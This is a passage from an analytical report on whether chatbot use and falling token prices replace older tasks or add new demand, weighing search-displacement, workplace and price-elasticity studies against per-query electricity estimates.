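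The choice of statistical method probably matters less. Gholami and colleagues used an older form of difference-in-differences that can give misleading results when effects build up over time, but Padilla and colleagues got largely the same results with an older method as with the newer one.

All the table's estimates of search volume after adoption come from desktop browsing. If someone stops searching on her laptop and asks the ChatGPT app on her phone instead, the data show fewer searches and no extra chatbot use. If she moves her Google searches to her phone for an unrelated reason, it looks as though a chatbot replaced them. Desktop data also describe households or machines, so one teenager's homework can change the figures for a whole family.

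Many popular claims that Google has survived ChatGPT rely on the number of people using Google, when they should use the number of queries. In the Comscore data, about 49% of active households used Google in any given month, and that share hardly changed while ChatGPT's rose from 4.6% to a peak of 7.9%. A household that cut its searches from 35 a week to 21 would still count as a Google user. Search Engine Journal makes a similar point about a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, in which 49% said they had ever used a chatbot and 60% said they read AI summaries on search pages. Neither figure measures how often they did so.

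OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting every question that prompts ChatGPT to search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Shi and colleagues' data had one ChatGPT session for every 150 Google searches. The two ratios are hard to compare because OpenAI's is more recent and isn't limited to American desktops, and one session can contain many questions. Neither ratio shows how often ChatGPT replaces Google searches, because people may also ask ChatGPT a question after searching Google, or ask something they would never have looked up.

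### When the search engine uses AI by default

A chatbot can replace a search or add to it, but the search itself can also become an AI request. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that Google's software displays automatically at the top of many search pages. Google later added AI Mode, a more conversational form of search that resembles a chatbot.

A tenant who searches Google for her council's rules on missed bins may now get an AI-written answer without asking for one. A browsing study would record a conventional search, just as it would have five years ago, but Google has also run an AI model, so the lighter tool now uses more energy. That increase occurs however elastic her own demand for AI is.

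The Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of the Google searches it recorded in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025). People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, about half the rate for pages without one. They stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed 900 Americans for a month, found the same pattern. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of cases.

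Gholami and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their data, people visited an average of 17 websites in search sessions with an AI Overview and 12 in sessions without one. But they count a session as having an AI Overview if one appears at any point, so a long session with many searches is more likely to qualify. Google also tends to show the summaries for complicated questions, which lead people to visit more sites anyway. The gap shrinks to about two sites when the researchers account for session length and compare each person with themselves, but even this comparison can't show what AI Overviews caused.

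A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of AI Overviews because chance decides who sees them. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users and, as they explain in ProMarket, used a browser extension to assign them at random to either standard Google or a different version of the search page. When an AI Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%, PPC Land reports. Clicks on adverts did not change.

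Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* found that people who saw the summaries were no more satisfied than people who did not, and found it no easier to get answers. Those who clicked through to a website spent about as long there whether or not they had seen summaries. The summaries seem to save people some clicks without making the search feel better.

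Shi and colleagues cite a second experiment, *AI in search reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience* (Wang, Gleason and colleagues, 2026), which had much the same finding, judging by its title. Experiments are much stronger evidence on this point than comparisons of pages with and without summaries.

Neither experiment was about energy, but the results bear on whether AI Overviews save enough follow-up searches and page visits to offset their own electricity use. The drop in clicks shows that they prevent some page visits, which would save a little electricity in servers and networks. It is less clear whether they also prevent follow-up searches, which would save more of Google's own electricity.

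Google has said that its AI features lead people to search more. If so, AI Overviews create induced demand, and some of the added searches will trigger further AI answers. But Google has not published a baseline for checking this claim. Total searches could rise because more people are online, people are asking new kinds of questions, or Google counts each follow-up in AI Mode as another search. A useful baseline would be the number of searches similar people make over the same months with AI features switched off. Google could easily measure this, since it can turn the features off for some users.

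The claim also counts against the hope that AI answers will save energy by settling questions faster. Google benefits if people search more, because it sells advertising beside the results, but electricity use would be lowest if a summary answered the question so well that the user stopped searching.

### The energy saved by avoided searches

The original estimate by Shi and colleagues, 3.14 fewer searches a week, makes a convenient starting point for an energy calculation. At Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search, the saving is

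3.14 × 0.3 = 0.94 watt-hours a week

The median Gemini prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, so the weekly saving of 0.94 watt-hours from fewer searches is enough for about four prompts. A household that cuts its searches by this much but sends more than four such prompts a week uses more electricity overall. Over a year, the reduction in searches saves 49 watt-hours, slightly more than the 41 that Couch estimates for one typical coding-agent session.

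This calculation assumes that access to ChatGPT Search caused the fall in searches, although the team's revised comparison found no overall change. It also assumes that a search still takes 0.3 watt-hours, that ChatGPT uses about as much energy per prompt as Gemini, and that the prompts are ordinary text. It leaves out the user's device, phone use and the websites she would have opened from the search page.

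The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The last two columns use 0.05 watt-hours per search, the lower figure, which accounts for Google's efficiency gains.

| Estimate | Searches avoided per week | Saving at 0.3 Wh per search | Equivalent prompts | Saving at 0.05 Wh per search | Equivalent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, revised, access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
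| Shi and colleagues, original version | 3.14 | 0.94 Wh | 3.9 | 0.16 Wh | 0.7 |
| Padilla and colleagues | 7.1 | 2.1 Wh | 8.8 | 0.35 Wh | 1.5 |
| Shi and colleagues, revised, adoption | 13.8 | 4.1 Wh | 17 | 0.69 Wh | 2.9 |

Whether these savings cover chatbot use depends on how many prompts people send. Shi and colleagues have a partial count for July 2025, when 6,056 logged-in desktop users sent 184,030 messages. That is about 30 per user over the month, or seven a week, and seven messages would use 1.6 watt-hours at the Gemini rate. The comparison is rough because Comscore may have missed some messages and these users are not the same group as the households in the table.

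With seven prompts a week, 3.14 avoided searches give a displacement rate of about 0.45. The break-even rate is 0.8 if a search uses 0.3 watt-hours and 4.8 if it uses 0.05. The two largest estimates in the table exceed the first rate, but none comes close to the second. Whether ordinary chatbot use saves electricity by replacing searches therefore depends at least as much on how much energy a modern search uses, which Google has not disclosed, as on how many searches are avoided.

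Opening fewer websites could add to the saving. In Shi and colleagues' data, about 31% of Google searches led to an outside website, compared with 5% of ChatGPT sessions, so avoiding 3.14 searches would mean roughly one fewer search that leads to another site. Spending less time at the laptop could save more energy than avoiding the searches, but only if the user switches it off sooner, and Padilla and colleagues found no detectable fall in adopters' total browsing.

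AI Overviews could cancel the saving. A household that cut its searches from 33.5 a week to 30.4 would still see five or six AI Overviews a week at Pew's rate of 18%. If each used more than about 0.17 watt-hours, together they would use more than the 0.94 watt-hours saved. An AI Overview may well use less energy than a chatbot reply, since the answers are short and Google can reuse them for common questions, but AI Overviews have probably become more common since March 2025.

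Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a long reasoning reply uses 3.9 watt-hours, so one such reply would cancel the energy saved by making 3.14 fewer searches a week for about four weeks.

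## Usage logs and workplace studies on replaced and added tasks

In about a fifth of ChatGPT messages, users ask for the kind of facts people look up with a search engine. In most of the rest, they ask for writing, advice, code or pictures. Before chatbots, they might have used a template or a spell-checker for these tasks, asked a colleague, or not done them at all. Company logs show what people ask for, and surveys and workplace studies give some idea of what they do with the time they save.

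### What people ask ChatGPT to do

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an AI model to sort messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts by topic. They gave the model up to ten earlier messages as context and compared its labels with human ones on a public set of conversations. The sample covers more than a million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Co-author David Deming, a Harvard economist, gives most of the detailed shares on the blog forklightning.

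The table groups these uses by what people probably did before. Deming calls information-seeking the closest substitute for web search. The other rows are judgements, because a log does not show what the user would have done without ChatGPT.

| Likely predecessor | What people ask for | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Facts, products, recipes | 21% |
| Spell-checker or translation tool | Edits to the user's own text, translation | 15% |
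| Template, form letter or blank page | Other writing | 13% |
| Another person, or a web search | Tutoring, how-to advice, health, ideas | 28% |
| Spreadsheet, calculator or script | Programming, mathematics, data analysis | About 8% |
| Varied, often nothing | Pictures, personal conversation, everything else | About 15% |

The advice row is the largest and the hardest to classify as replaced or added tasks. A tenant who asks ChatGPT how to challenge a rent increase might otherwise have searched the web, rung an advice line or paid the increase. The second row is also uncertain, since people often ask for comments on tone or argument, which a spell-checker can't give.

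Even generous assumptions about these rows do not produce a large electricity saving. If every message in the search and advice rows replaced one web search, the displacement rate across all messages would be about 0.5. The break-even rate for an ordinary prompt is at least 0.8 if a search uses 0.3 watt-hours. To break even, each search or advice message would therefore have to replace at least 1.6 searches on average, or nearly ten if a search uses only 0.05 watt-hours.

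Replacing spell-checkers saves little electricity compared with what ChatGPT uses. If every message in the second row replaced a spell-check, the saving would offset about 0.4% of the electricity ChatGPT uses for all messages, based on the earlier rough estimate of 0.006 watt-hours per spell-check. Online translation services probably use more electricity than spell-checkers because, like ChatGPT, they run AI models in data centres, but translation accounts for under 5% of messages.

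### Growth in personal use and heavier tasks

Personal use has grown much faster than work use. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages rose 3.4-fold and non-work messages eightfold, raising the non-work share to 73%. More than two-thirds of the growth in personal use came from people who already had accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) similarly reports that people who joined from October 2025 sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

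Since most users pay nothing, this growth can't be a response to lower prices. People may be gradually bringing more of their old tasks to ChatGPT, or they may be thinking of new ones, and the logs fit either explanation. The count of tasks tried is also cumulative, so it cannot fall.

The mix of uses has shifted since the original study. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that advice, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses, but the share of messages involving images and other media reached 7.8% after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Many of those images probably replace nothing, because few people would have paid an illustrator for casual images such as birthday cards.

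One type of chatbot use can account for a small share of messages but a large share of electricity. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which covers the chatbot Claude, a typical work conversation that produces an explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median one. Conversations about building an app use more than three times the median, or at least 15 times as many as an explanation. Prompt counts can be just as misleading as message counts. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the median session with Anthropic's coding agent that produces one contains a single human prompt.

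Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, counted tokens instead of messages on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Coding and role-play had notably large shares of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are not typical chatbot users, and its labels come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. Still, programming makes up only 4% of ChatGPT messages but very likely a much larger share of AI's electricity use. OpenAI's public figures miss much of the heaviest use because they exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical work.

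### What Danish workers did with the time they saved

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers from 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including teaching, law, accounting and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to official records of earnings and hours, so the researchers could compare them with what employers reported.

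Chatbot users said they saved an average of 25 minutes on each day they used one. Most did not use one every day, so the saving came to 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The saving was 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use, compared with 0.6% for teachers whose schools did not.

About 80% of users spent the saved time on other job tasks, 25% spent more time on the task that had become quicker, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure. Respondents could choose more than one answer. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of the same study, reports 85% and about 30% for the first two figures.

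Shutting down a 50-watt laptop 25 minutes earlier would save about 21 watt-hours, enough for nearly 90 ordinary Gemini prompts, but people appear to have kept working. The revised paper compares users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. It finds no change in recorded hours up to December 2024 and rules out an average effect larger than 2%. If users had cut their hours by the full 2.8% they said they saved, the study would probably have detected it.

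Recorded hours are an imperfect measure, though. A salaried employee's records may match her contracted hours more closely than the hours she works, and they would leave out an evening spent answering email. The time savings are also self-reported, and Humlum and Vestergaard think they may be too high.

The survey also asked whether chatbots had created additional work. In the first version of the paper, 17% of users said yes. About 11% of users had taken on new tasks, 4% were doing more of the same tasks, and 2% were doing both. The revision sorts the new AI-related tasks by type. About 42% involve producing content, such as drafts and ideas, about 35% involve checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about 26% involve fitting chatbots into existing work, for example by writing a company policy on their use.

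Some of this work falls on people who don't use chatbots. About 10% of teachers who had never used one reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A council employee who has to read longer complaints is in a similar position. Studies that compare users with non-users will tend to understate this extra work because both groups get it.

The Danish study is the best evidence available on a broad set of office jobs, but it provides little information about agents. In late 2024, the typical user opened a chatbot every third or fourth day. The survey measured time and tasks rather than output, so it can't show how many more reports or lines of code those workers produced.

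### A randomised trial of an office assistant

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month randomised trial that Microsoft ran at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Some employees received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The researchers used records from the software itself rather than relying on people's memories.

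Employees who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. Across everyone who was offered it, including people who rarely used it, the drop was 1.3 hours, which is a better estimate of what happens when a firm buys the software. People also finished documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly.

A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that people with Copilot replied to the same number of email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat sooner. This is one of the few direct measurements of output, and it is evidence against the idea that faster writing automatically means more writing. But employees can only reply to the messages they get, and many of the people writing to them had no Copilot. If everyone in a firm could draft an email in seconds, employees might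 receive more of them. A count of conversations also doesn't show whether the replies got longer.

The researchers' hypothesis about the meetings resembles direct rebound. Copilot can transcribe and summarise a meeting, which makes each one more useful. Workers may respond by moving more of their work into meetings, such as additional brainstorming sessions, instead of attending fewer meetings.

### The Berkeley study of work intensity

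Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people used AI at an American technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed the office two days a week and did about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. The company offered AI subscriptions to all staff but did not require anyone to use them (ITPro, *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*).

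Laura Counts reports for the university that the researchers found employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' description of the new routine in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. Some employees wrote code by hand while AI produced an alternative version. Others ran several agents at once, or returned to long-postponed tasks because an agent could work on them in the background.

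Each of these habits would raise electricity use. If a programmer writes code herself and also has an agent write it, the agent uses additional electricity even when she chooses the agent's code. The revived tasks are closer to induced demand, although some might eventually have been done anyway.

The study is good evidence of how AI can add to work, but poor evidence of how often it does so across most offices, because it covers one company in an industry that adopted AI early. It also has no comparison group, so a product launch or a round of redundancies could also have lengthened the working day.

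The Berkeley study's account of longer hours is compatible with the Danish records, despite the apparent conflict. The Berkeley researchers could see people working in the evening, which payroll data may not show. They also studied a technology firm in 2025, when agents could already do useful work unattended, whereas the Danish data end in 2024 and include many teachers and clerks.

### More of the same work, and work that was never worth doing

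Saved time can lead to more AI use in two ways. People may produce more of what they already produced, such as longer documents, extra drafts or more code, or they may take on tasks that previously took too much effort to be worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a housing officer answers 20 complaints a day from templates. She switches to a chatbot and habitually asks for two drafts of each reply. She also starts sending ten tenants a day an update on their repairs, which she never had time for before. She now sends 50 prompts a day in place of 20 uses of a template, so the displacement rate is 20/50, or 0.4. With one draft per reply and no updates, it would be 1. If the replies also get longer, each prompt uses more electricity, but the number of prompts stays the same.

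The Danish survey found that people both took on new tasks and did more of their existing ones, though new tasks were more common. The most detailed figures on output come from Anthropic (2025), which surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. For almost every type of task, such as fixing errors or adding features, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more.

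Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* estimated that, on average, 27% of the work they did with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise". Examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Staff also mentioned small annoyances in the code that they could finally fix, and such repairs made up 8.6% of tasks in the company's records of its coding agent.

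If Claude is involved in 59% of the work and 27% of that is new, then about 16% of all the work is new. The new share appears larger in the company's count of finished code changes, which rose by 67% per engineer per day after the engineering department adopted the coding agent. For every 100 changes before, there were now 167, so 40% of the new total was additional.

The two figures measure different things, and several factors could explain the gap. Many of the additional changes may be work that someone would have done later. If so, growth would slow once the backlog cleared, and those changes would not count as induced demand over a long enough period. Engineers may also split their work into smaller changes when an agent writes them. The 67% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, so some of the rise may have other causes.

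The 27% figure is also imprecise, because respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide and people struggle to say what they would have done without a tool they use all day. Anthropic sells Claude and its staff are among its most enthusiastic users, so their answers are probably near the top of the range for 2025. The company acknowledges that a study by METR, a research nonprofit, found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. It also says its data do not show where the saved time went.

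Even so, the survey gives a rough idea of how quickly new tasks can outweigh savings. Couch estimates that a typical coding-agent session uses 41 watt-hours. A dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built therefore adds at least that much, since it replaces no older tool. If 27 of every 100 sessions are like this, they add about 1,100 watt-hours. To offset that, each of the other 73 would have to save about 15 watt-hours beyond its own 41, which comes to more than an hour of laptop use per session.

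Wider surveys also find that AI increases the range of what people do, though they measure it less precisely. Of about 9,700 regular Claude users in the June 2026 report, 86% said AI had made their work faster and 82% said it had widened its scope. About 30% of them work in computing, compared with 4% of American employees. The survey asked about their experience in general, so "scope" may cover anything from a single unfamiliar task to a new line of business.

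All this evidence comes from workplaces, but nearly three-quarters of messages on ChatGPT's consumer accounts are unrelated to work. Nobody counts the meal plans, birthday poems or letters to the council that a household produces. If volunteers kept time diaries for a few weeks before and after getting access to a chatbot, combining the diaries with chatbot logs could help show which tasks it replaced and which it added.

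### Have chatbots replaced templates and simple software?

A researcher would need records of template use from before and after people got a chatbot, and from a similar group without one, to show that the chatbot replaced templates. An employer could collect these fairly easily by giving a chatbot to a random half of its staff and counting how often each half opened a saved letter, ran a grammar check or built a spreadsheet. The Copilot trial combined random assignment with detailed records from office software, but its headline results concern email, documents and meetings rather than the tools people stopped using.

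Falling sales of grammar checkers or template subscriptions would be weaker evidence that chatbots are replacing these tools, because a firm might cancel a licence when its word processor adds the same feature.

Browsing records are one of the few sources of evidence. Padilla and colleagues studied websites other than search engines and found that people visited education sites less after they started using a chatbot. They also visited Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, less often, but their visits to Wikipedia and Reddit did not change significantly. These results, and a possible fall in visits to online tools such as equation solvers, suggest that chatbots replace websites where people go for a worked answer. However, the Stack Overflow result is based on only 287 people, and the chatbot mostly replaced help from other programmers there, not software.

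Some chatbot use also replaces paid help. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, 27% of respondents said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. How much electricity this saves depends on what the translator or bookkeeper who would have been hired does instead. The same applies to a writer when a chatbot produces the page.

A chatbot built into an older program often replaces nothing. When a user asks Copilot for a draft in Word, Word stays open and its spell-checker runs on every sentence the AI writes. More than half of the writing requests in ChatGPT's logs are for edits or translations of text the user supplies, so the chatbot adds a step after someone has already written the text with another tool.

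## Price and usage data on how demand responds to cheaper tokens

Most chatbot users pay nothing per message, but businesses that buy AI by the token can respond to its price. The most careful study of these businesses estimates a price elasticity of demand just above one. That figure includes customers who switch sellers, so the elasticity of total use is probably well below one in the short run. Nobody has a good estimate for the long run, when firms have had time to reorganise their work around cheaper AI.

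### Price differences between hosts of the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses records from the AI marketplace OpenRouter. Because anyone can download and run an open model, several companies often host the same one at different prices. The researchers collected 32,539 observations of hosts' prices and daily token counts for open models. They left out closed models, such as Claude, because every host charges nearly the same price for them.

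| What the estimate compares | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All models and hosts, adjusting only for the date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Prices for the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Changes in one host's price, relative to other hosts of the same model that day | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate of 0.55 is too low because better models tend to cost more and attract more users. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per million tokens and a weak one costs 25 cents, yet developers use both equally. A comparison of the two would show no effect of price, because the strong model's higher quality offsets its higher price.

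Comparing hosts' prices for the same model removes that problem and roughly doubles the estimate. But a cheap host might also be more reliable, which would explain some of its popularity. So the researchers checked how each host's use changed when its price moved relative to its rivals'. The estimate barely changed, so lasting differences between hosts had probably not distorted it much.

The standard error is 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. The study therefore can't establish that it is above one, the threshold for backfire when energy per token and price fall together.

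The elasticity for total use should be smaller still, because some of the tokens a host gains by cutting its price certainly come from other hosts. Suppose ten hosts each sell 100 million tokens of the same model a day, and one of them cuts its price by 10%. At an elasticity of 1.11, its sales rise to about 112 million. If we assume, for illustration, that nine million of the extra 12 million come from the other hosts, total use grows by only three million. A 10% cut by all ten hosts would then raise total use by about 3%, an elasticity of roughly 0.3.

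Some of the switching is automatic, because developers can let OpenRouter's software choose the host, and it tends to pick cheap ones. When it sends an existing request to a cheaper host, the switch appears in the data as a response to price, even though nobody has used more AI.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against backfire in the short run. They do not rule it out in the long run, because firms may need years to decide where to use AI, and falling prices over those years could lead to far more use, for example by persuading firms to build AI into their products.

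Usage data from model launches hint that cheaper models can induce new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. But two cheaper models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, gained many users with no visible loss to other leading models. Grok was free on one popular coding app at the time. The study followed daily use for only 20 days either side of each launch and had no comparison group, so the growth could have had another cause, such as a large new customer arriving in the same weeks.

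### An estimate that depends on the size of the market

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) covers both closed and open models over 27 weeks from August 2025. Each model's posted price rarely changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers, whose average prices varied more, and estimated demand for each group.

That average can fall simply because customers choose a cheaper model within the group. To reduce this problem, Lisk used only the price differences predicted by measures of the competition each group faced, such as its number of rivals.

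The method also needs a figure for the size of the whole market, including tokens that developers bought elsewhere or could have bought but didn't, which OpenRouter can't observe. When Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter's, the elasticity for a typical group was 0.78. Other assumptions gave different estimates.

| Assumed market (OpenRouter = 1) | Elasticity for one group | Implied elasticity of total OpenRouter use |
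|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | Model breaks down | – |

The last column applies Lisk's equations to a price cut by every company at once. Customers then have no reason to switch between groups, so extra use can come only from outside OpenRouter. The elasticity of total use is the model's price coefficient multiplied by the outside share of the market. If the market is twice OpenRouter's size, the outside share is half and the elasticity is 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.11. A 10% price cut would then raise total use by only about 1%.

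The low estimates are weak evidence that total demand responds so little to price. OpenRouter's weekly traffic tripled during the study, but the method removes anything that affects all products in the same week. The estimates therefore come largely from the model's assumptions. They still illustrate how much larger the elasticity can be for one product than for the whole market.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

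Large price cuts in the summer of 2026 came closer to a natural experiment. On 9 July, OpenAI had launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the most powerful), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). From 27 July to 14 August, developers could buy Terra and Luna through OpenRouter at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, bringing the total reductions on OpenRouter to 90% and 60%.

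OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with the weeks before it. The table also shows the spending and elasticities those figures imply, ignoring the three days before the list prices fell.

| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
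| Sol | None | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | – |

The discounts almost certainly caused most of the jump. Sol launched on the same day as the other two models, but its price had not changed, and its use rose by only 11%. When Sol's price was halved on 17 August, its use also jumped immediately. But all three models were less than three weeks old when the first discount began, so some of the growth may have come from developers trying a new product.

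The elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9 again include switching from other models. OpenRouter reports that Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on its platform rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and that about three-quarters of this gain came from other companies' models. Because shares add up to 100%, rivals' shares would have fallen even if they had kept every customer, so the figures don't establish displacement.

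Suppose OpenRouter handled 1,000 tokens before the discount, seven of them on Terra and Luna. If use of those two models grew 12-fold to 84 tokens while use of all others stayed at 993, their share would rise to 7.8% even though they replaced no use of other models. Actual combined use of other companies' models rose slightly during the discount, though use of Anthropic's fell. Because OpenRouter's traffic had been growing by more than 4% a week the previous winter, rivals may still have lost business, but the published figures don't show how much, if any.

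The data are also unclear about lasting effects. More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. About 32% of them used either model in the six days afterwards, and about 18% used them at least as much as before. However, prices had not returned to their original levels, because OpenAI's own cuts remained and Luna still cost 80% less than at its launch.

The price of both models doubled when the half-price offer ended, yet their daily use was then 38% higher than during the discount. This was probably because a few large customers were expanding for other reasons, and OpenRouter credits "a few whales". Since a handful of accounts can outweigh a doubling in price, six days of data are very weak evidence of how demand responds to price.

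OpenRouter could get a much better answer by offering a random group of customers a discount on every model for a year and comparing their total token use with everyone else's. Use that shifted from one model to another would cancel out in the total. The company would also need to ask customers whether they had moved work to OpenRouter from other services.

### Prices halved while business spending stalled

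Silicon Data, which tracks AI and chip prices, and Ramp, which provides company cards and spending software, publish token price indexes that cover more of the market. Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that by October 2026, Silicon Data's index had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens, and Ramp's had fallen 48% from its February peak of $1.22. Token use kept rising, but Ramp customers' spending on tokens was flat for two consecutive months.

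With an elasticity of one, use grows just enough to offset lower prices, so spending stays flat. The October data fit this pattern. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that the price per million tokens fell 21% in a month, while businesses' token spending rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. These figures imply that token use rose by 27% to 29%.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports that by late November, newer OpenRouter figures also showed spending levelling off. Kedrosky interprets this as elasticity approaching zero, but level spending as prices fall suggests a value near one. If elasticity were zero, cheaper tokens would not increase use, and spending would fall as fast as prices.

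However, more firms were adopting AI and the models were improving, both of which would have raised use without any price cut, so flat spending doesn't measure the elasticity. The elasticity for price alone could be below one. Fixed budgets could also explain the flat spending. Uber capped its employees' AI use after spending its annual Claude Code budget in four months, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). A fixed budget keeps spending flat however far prices fall, whether or not the firm has useful work for the extra tokens.

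The spending data are also less firm than the headlines suggest. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies, so a few firms can move the total. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that monthly spending at this top 1% fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee, and notes that many engineers take holidays that month. It also revises July's figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 because more transactions had come in. By October the figure was $10,200, which is hard to reconcile with Kharazian's remark to Axios in late November that the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest.

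A price index can also fall without anyone cutting a price. Among businesses that Ramp tracked in April 2026, a million tokens cost $1.00 on average with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A firm that moved half its work from Opus to Haiku would lower its average price by 30%, even if both prices stayed the same. By September, Ramp found, cheaper models were driving the growth in tokens, and some firms had made them the default for staff.

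A rise in token prices can be mistaken for growing demand. Despite its name, Silicon Data's "Token Expenditure Index" measures the average price of a token, not total spending. In June, Fortune cited the index when it reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, and an economist explained the increase by the Jevons paradox. The rise in the index meant that customers were paying more per token, perhaps because they had moved to better models.

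### Elasticities of four and above

Some commentators calculate much higher elasticities by dividing the growth in use by the fall in price. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, concludes that a 1% fall in price leads to 4.3% more tokens among Ramp's customers and 6.8% more on OpenRouter. The Ramp figure comes from an 11.1-fold rise in tokens while the price fell 43%:

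ln(11.1) / −ln(0.57) = 4.3

The underlying figures are inconsistent. Spending should equal tokens multiplied by price, so 11.1 times the tokens at 57% of the price should mean 6.3 times the spending, but the figure given is 4.7 times. If the token and spending figures are correct, the price must have fallen by 58%, and the same method gives an elasticity of 2.8.

| Data used by Tunguz | Tokens | Spending | Elasticity from the stated price | Elasticity from spending and tokens |
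|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, shorter period | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026 | 84.8 times | 28.8 times | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| OpenRouter | 50 times | 21 times | 6.8 | 4.5 |

The mismatch may arise because Ramp collects its data from different groups of firms. Its general spending figures cover more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. Ramp developed its newer token-tracking tool with about 1,300 businesses, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*. Kharazian acknowledges in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that this group is somewhat more technical.

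Even with the arithmetic corrected, the ratio would not measure how demand responds to price, because it counts all the growth in use as a result of the fall in price, and much of that growth came before the price fell. Ramp's index was about $0.63 in October 2026 and still falling. If the November price was 46% of the January 2025 price, as Tunguz reports, the January 2025 price was probably between $1.10 and $1.40, close to the February 2026 peak of $1.22.

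Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold from January 2025 to January 2026. Because prices changed little overall, token use must have grown by roughly as much. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed fairly level during 2025 while traffic grew rapidly. Dividing that growth by a near-zero price change would give a near-infinite elasticity.

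The price of a given level of capability fell steeply. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years, or about 32 times cheaper each year. Customers paid a similar amount per token but got a much better model. Measured against the price of a given capability, a 13-fold rise in use in a year gives a modest elasticity of about 0.7. The same growth can suggest an enormous response if the calculation uses the price customers paid per token, because that price changed little.

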